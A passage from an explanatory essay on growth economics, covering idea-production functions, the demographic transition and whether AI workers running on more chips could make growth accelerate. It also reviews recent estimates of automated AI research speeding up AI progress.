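When β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. For growth to stay constant, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, L^λ grows at λn, while A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting these equal gives

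steady growth rate of A = λn/β.

Economists call this model semi-endogenous. Growth comes from research within the model, but in the long run its rate depends on how fast the number of researchers is growing, not on how many there are. A government that doubles the number of researchers once speeds up growth only temporarily. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, technology ends up about 25 per cent above the path it would otherwise have followed, and then grows at the old rate.

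The value of 3.1 comes from the published version of Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). It applies to the whole US economy between 1930 and 2015 and assumes λ = 1. They measured research productivity by dividing productivity growth by the number of researchers that research spending could pay for. By the 2017 calculation, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. They also found declines in narrower fields. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

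The estimate depends on several choices. Roodman adjusted research spending for consumer prices instead of researchers' wages and got β = 4.0. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that λ is hard to estimate separately. If researchers get in each other's way, their numbers account for some of the decline in their productivity, and β must be lower. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) still cites 3.1 as the estimate for the whole economy, but its own model uses a value equivalent to 1.2.

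Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the interpretation. Using records of all US firms with employees, they found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, but growth from other sources declined. If they are right, β partly measures whatever else has held productivity back, such as regulation or firms benefiting less from each other's ideas. However, patents cover only some ideas, and the same rate of economic growth still takes far more research than it once did.

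### Can the loop accelerate if ideas get harder to find?

A positive β does not rule out accelerating growth in a Malthusian world, because better technology also brings more people to look for the next idea, as *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains. At the Malthusian limit A rises in step with L^θ, so A^(−β) can be replaced by L^(−θβ) in Jones's formula. This makes the growth rate of population proportional to

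L^(λ − θβ).

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than θβ, which means that the new people must add more to research than its growing difficulty takes away.

Kremer estimated that the exponent was about 1. He assumed that the same λ and β also explained modern growth, which gave λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. These values mean that researchers help one another and that ideas get harder to find only slowly. With the figures from Bloom and colleagues (λ = 1 and β = 3.1) and land's share at one third, the exponent is about −0.03 and population growth doesn't accelerate. This supports Garfinkel's further objection that newer estimates may remove the acceleration from Kremer's model.

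The result is sensitive to land's share, though. Kremer called one third a generous estimate and used 0.1 in an example that also included capital. With θ at 0.1, the exponent is 0.69, and growth accelerates strongly even with β at 3.1. It is also doubtful that a value of β estimated from American research since 1930 applies to people who were domesticating crops.

### The demographic transition and a shrinking population

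The loop continues only if higher output keeps increasing the population. In his fuller model, Kremer assumed that population growth rises with income in poor societies but falls with it in rich ones, where higher wages mean parents give up more pay to spend time raising children, and where they invest more in education. While technology improves slowly, population can almost keep up and income hardly rises. Once technology improves faster than people can multiply, income rises and families eventually become smaller, a change known as the demographic transition.

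According to UN figures that Roodman cites, women had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–20. By 2020 world population was growing by about 1 per cent a year, whereas Kremer's fitted line implies about 4 per cent. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that the demographic transition helps explain both why growth accelerated for thousands of years and why income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily.

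Steady growth is still something of a puzzle for Jones's formula. US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about the same rate. This is probably because the country devoted a growing share of its resources to research, so research effort has grown much faster than population, by 4.3 per cent a year since the 1930s. That share cannot rise forever, and if the number of researchers grew only as fast as the population, at 0.7 per cent a year, technology would eventually improve by about 0.2 per cent a year (with λ = 1 and β = 3.1).

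In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) considered what happens if population shrinks. Fertility in high-income countries was about 1.7 children per woman in the 2019 figures he used, below the slightly more than two needed to keep a population constant. A constant population would keep producing ideas, and living standards would rise without limit, though more and more slowly. But if population shrinks, living standards approach a ceiling. If the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year, all future research adds up to only about 100 years of work at today's numbers.

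If technology now grows at rate r and population shrinks at rate η, technology eventually levels off at

(1 + βr/(λη))^(1/β)

times its present level. With both rates at 1 per cent, λ = 1 and β = 3, living standards end up 59 per cent higher than today. With λ = 3/4 and β = 2, they end up 91 per cent higher. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, the total gain would be only about 170 per cent. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears. When he let parents choose how many children to have, he found that a society could get stuck on this path if it waited too long to adopt policies that support larger families. A rising share of researchers could postpone the end of growth, but to avoid it, a shrinking population would need something other than people to produce ideas.

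## AI workers as a new kind of population growth

In Kremer's model, higher output led to more people and so to more ideas, until the demographic transition ended this feedback loop. AI workers might restore it. A rich economy can buy more chips, which can run more AI workers. If AI workers produce ideas and output as people do, the extra output pays for still more chips, and growth could speed up again.

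The number of AI workers depends on the number of chips, their speed and how much computing each worker needs. In a hypothetical example, a million chips run ten AI workers each, or 10 million in all. If the economy then doubles its stock of chips, hardware researchers double each chip's speed, and software researchers halve the computing each worker needs, the economy can run 80 million. Chips limit the number of AI workers much as land limited the number of people in Malthus's account, but investment can add chips, whereas Kremer assumed a fixed amount of land. AI workers can also start sooner, because a new copy of an AI system has everything the original learned in training, while a child needs many years of care and schooling before inventing anything.

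Davidson made an earlier form of this argument in 2021, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made another in 2023.

### How much work AI would have to take over

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derived a condition under which the loop makes growth accelerate, which they call explosive growth:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/(ℓβ_A) > 1.

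Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in all other research. Each β measures how much harder it becomes to make new improvements in that field as earlier ones accumulate, and ℓ is labour's share of output.

The condition comes from tracing the effects of a 1 per cent rise in the number of AI workers. If AI does a share f_S of software research, research effort rises by f_S per cent, and software ends up f_S/β_S per cent better than it would have been. The same chips can then run f_S/β_S per cent more AI workers. Hardware research works the same way. AI workers also raise output, both by producing goods and by finding new ideas, and the economy spends part of the extra output on chips. (Dividing by ℓ allows for the additional machines that firms build when technology improves.) If these four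 effects together add more than another 1 per cent to the number of AI workers, each round of increases is larger than the last, and growth accelerates.

With β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and ℓ = 0.6, the condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.54f_A > 1.

| Tasks that AI does | Total | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% everywhere | 0.38 | No |
| 13.3% everywhere | 1.00 | Only above this share |
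| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 1.00 | Only above this share |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | No, it only reaches the threshold |
| All software research, 5% everywhere else | 1.33 | Yes |

Hardware research counts for so much because its β is low, which means that each improvement in chips makes the next only slightly harder. The number of researchers needed to double chip density rose 18-fold, but chips improved enormously over the same period. With β at 0.2, research becomes 18 times harder only after chips have improved by a factor of nearly two million.

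Davidson and colleagues also simulated the last case in the table, with the model calibrated to trends in AI progress. Output became infinite within six years. Real output can't become infinite, so the result means that growth would become extremely fast before something outside the model stopped it. The simulation doesn't predict when AI will take over this much work. The result also depends on β_S, which researchers have estimated from only a few years of data. If β_S were 1.5, the total would fall to 0.99, and growth would no longer accelerate.

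### Weak links

The condition treats tasks as fairly good substitutes, so that doing much more of one can make up for doing little of another, but often it can't. Designing a house in a second, for example, does not get it built any sooner if there are too few electricians. Economists use the term "weak link" for a necessary task that improves slowly and so holds back everything else.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks that AI may well speed up growth but that weak links will delay the acceleration. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that included the spread of electricity, engines and the internet.

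Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculated what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of output, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the formula works like saving time on a job. If 2 minutes of a 100-minute job go on software and software becomes instant, the job takes 98 minutes, and people can do about 2 per cent more of them.

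| σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of output) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. At 0.3, unlimited machine work on 95 per cent of all tasks would make the economy only about 3.6 times as large. (They give the gain from cognitive work as 18 per cent, but their formula yields 19.)

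These gains are a weaker objection to the AI loop than they seem, because they leave out research. Software matters in the loop mostly because it helps produce new ideas, and we can learn little about that from the value of today's software. Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulated an economy in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation, using two different assumptions about how fast machines improve.

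In one version of the projection, machines get better at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as they have across US private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be with constant growth. In the other version, the gap is 9.5 points everywhere, as it has been in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Even this faster version, which starts in 2020, takes about 40 years to reach that point.

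### How soon AI could do the remaining tasks

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent growth from accelerating if AI takes over tasks fast enough, because a task holds the economy back only until a machine can do it. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once AI has automated the last of these weak links. The two sides disagree about how quickly AI will take over the tasks that people still do.

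Jones and Tonetti base their answer on past automation. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate which of them machines did each year, and concluded that the automated share in private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation had actually been half as fast, their lower bound for how much faster machines improve than people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their forecasts are also sensitive to the version of the model. In February, according to Balsinde, their model in *Past Automation and Future AI* put infinite income about two centuries away even with full automation. The computer-industry version in the March paper brought it forward by well over a century.

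More fundamentally, history may be a poor guide here. Looms, lorries and spreadsheets each took over a few tasks, and inventors had to design a new machine for the next few. AI workers that learned new tasks as people do could take over the remaining ones much faster. But Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that may need people for decades, and some of it, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a confused patient through the night, requires capable robots as well as capable software. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. In a later version of Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent.

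Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, which improves every machine at once. The model therefore cannot show AI research speeding up AI in particular, or inventors concentrating on whatever is holding output back, which they have good reason to do because scarce work is expensive. This argument about scarcity is closer to the theory of induced innovation than to Simon's claim about population size.

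Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" whose number grows with investment. This alone would change less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely in any task that machines can do. AI workers would speed up growth in their model only by taking over tasks that other machines can't do.

### Does a copy count as another mind?

Simon's argument depends on additional people having different ideas. If 100 researchers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If 100 copies of an AI system all try the same approach, the chance stays at 1 per cent. Real copies fall between these extremes, because their answers vary at random and users can give them different information and instructions.

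Duplicated effort lowers λ in the idea production function. If λ were 0.5 for AI workers and each β stayed the same, the total for full automation of software research and 5 per cent of everything else would fall from 1.33 to 0.69. But human researchers also duplicate one another's work, and when economists estimate β from past research assuming λ = 1, their estimates already include the effect of that duplication. AI workers would therefore weaken the loop only if they duplicated one another's work more than human researchers do.

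How much copies of an AI model duplicate each other's work depends on how many different problems they have to work on. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published the results of giving one model about 4,000 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that it produced results on 372 of them, 63 per cent of which were full solutions, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. Copies working on 4,000 separate problems duplicate little of each other's work, but duplication is more likely when thousands of copies try to improve the same AI system.

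The mathematics of 2026 shows that AI can create new ideas. Marian Tupy, who reran Simon's bet with Gale Pooley, had claimed in 2022 that only human beings do so. Only 21 per cent of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through cases, and most of the others proved or disproved general statements. In *The Mathocalypse*, a computer scientist's account of the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote of "clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described how the model had used a favourite trick of his in "deeply creative" solutions to two unrelated problems. This could be seen as only recombining known ideas, but Sauer noted that mathematicians are themselves said to reuse just a few tricks.

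The pace is also new. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Some of the solutions came from people working closely with AI. One of them, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with the company's internal models. The count ranks problems by how often papers mention them, so it measures progress on questions mathematicians care about, not the economic value of the answers. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.

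Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case for AI workers, because they can check proofs by computer and need no laboratory. AI research itself is less favourable, because researchers have to test ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. It lists experiments, data and human judgement among the possible weak links in AI research. If experiments are a weak link, a company that doubles its AI researchers without adding chips will mostly accumulate untested ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes AI systems as an expanding research workforce that shortages of computing or data could slow down. Attempts to measure how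 well extra researchers can substitute for experiments have so far been inconclusive.

### Is the loop already running?

The best evidence on AI research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

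Outsiders cannot check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that no bottleneck or sharp fall in returns has appeared so far. But the estimate covers only one company and tasks with clear measures of success. It also does not show whether progress would keep speeding up if the company stopped adding chips and staff.

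Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability, raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on this index. To estimate the actual increase per point, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on productivity, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. The true figure may be lower because the engineers probably overstated their gains.

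The calculation's reassuring result depends on the assumption that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of a tenfold cut. With that estimate and no other changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent is enough. The effect of each percentage point also seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

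Other figures in the same paper support the opposite conclusion. An extra point of capability appears to be worth about as much as 16 to 35 per cent more AI workers. How much this raises total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI workers. That share would have to be at least half to reach the 15 per cent threshold, and AI companies have not published the actual figure.

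AI has had much less effect on the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. These figures are the executives' own estimates. They are also a poor guide to later growth, because firms may take years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

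This gap is consistent with AI improving fastest at work that computers can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and it could continue for some time without making the whole economy grow faster. Speeding up further would probably require buying more chips. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at leading AI companies grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But these companies still get most of their money from investors, so the chips they buy today depend largely on what investors expect AI workers to produce later.
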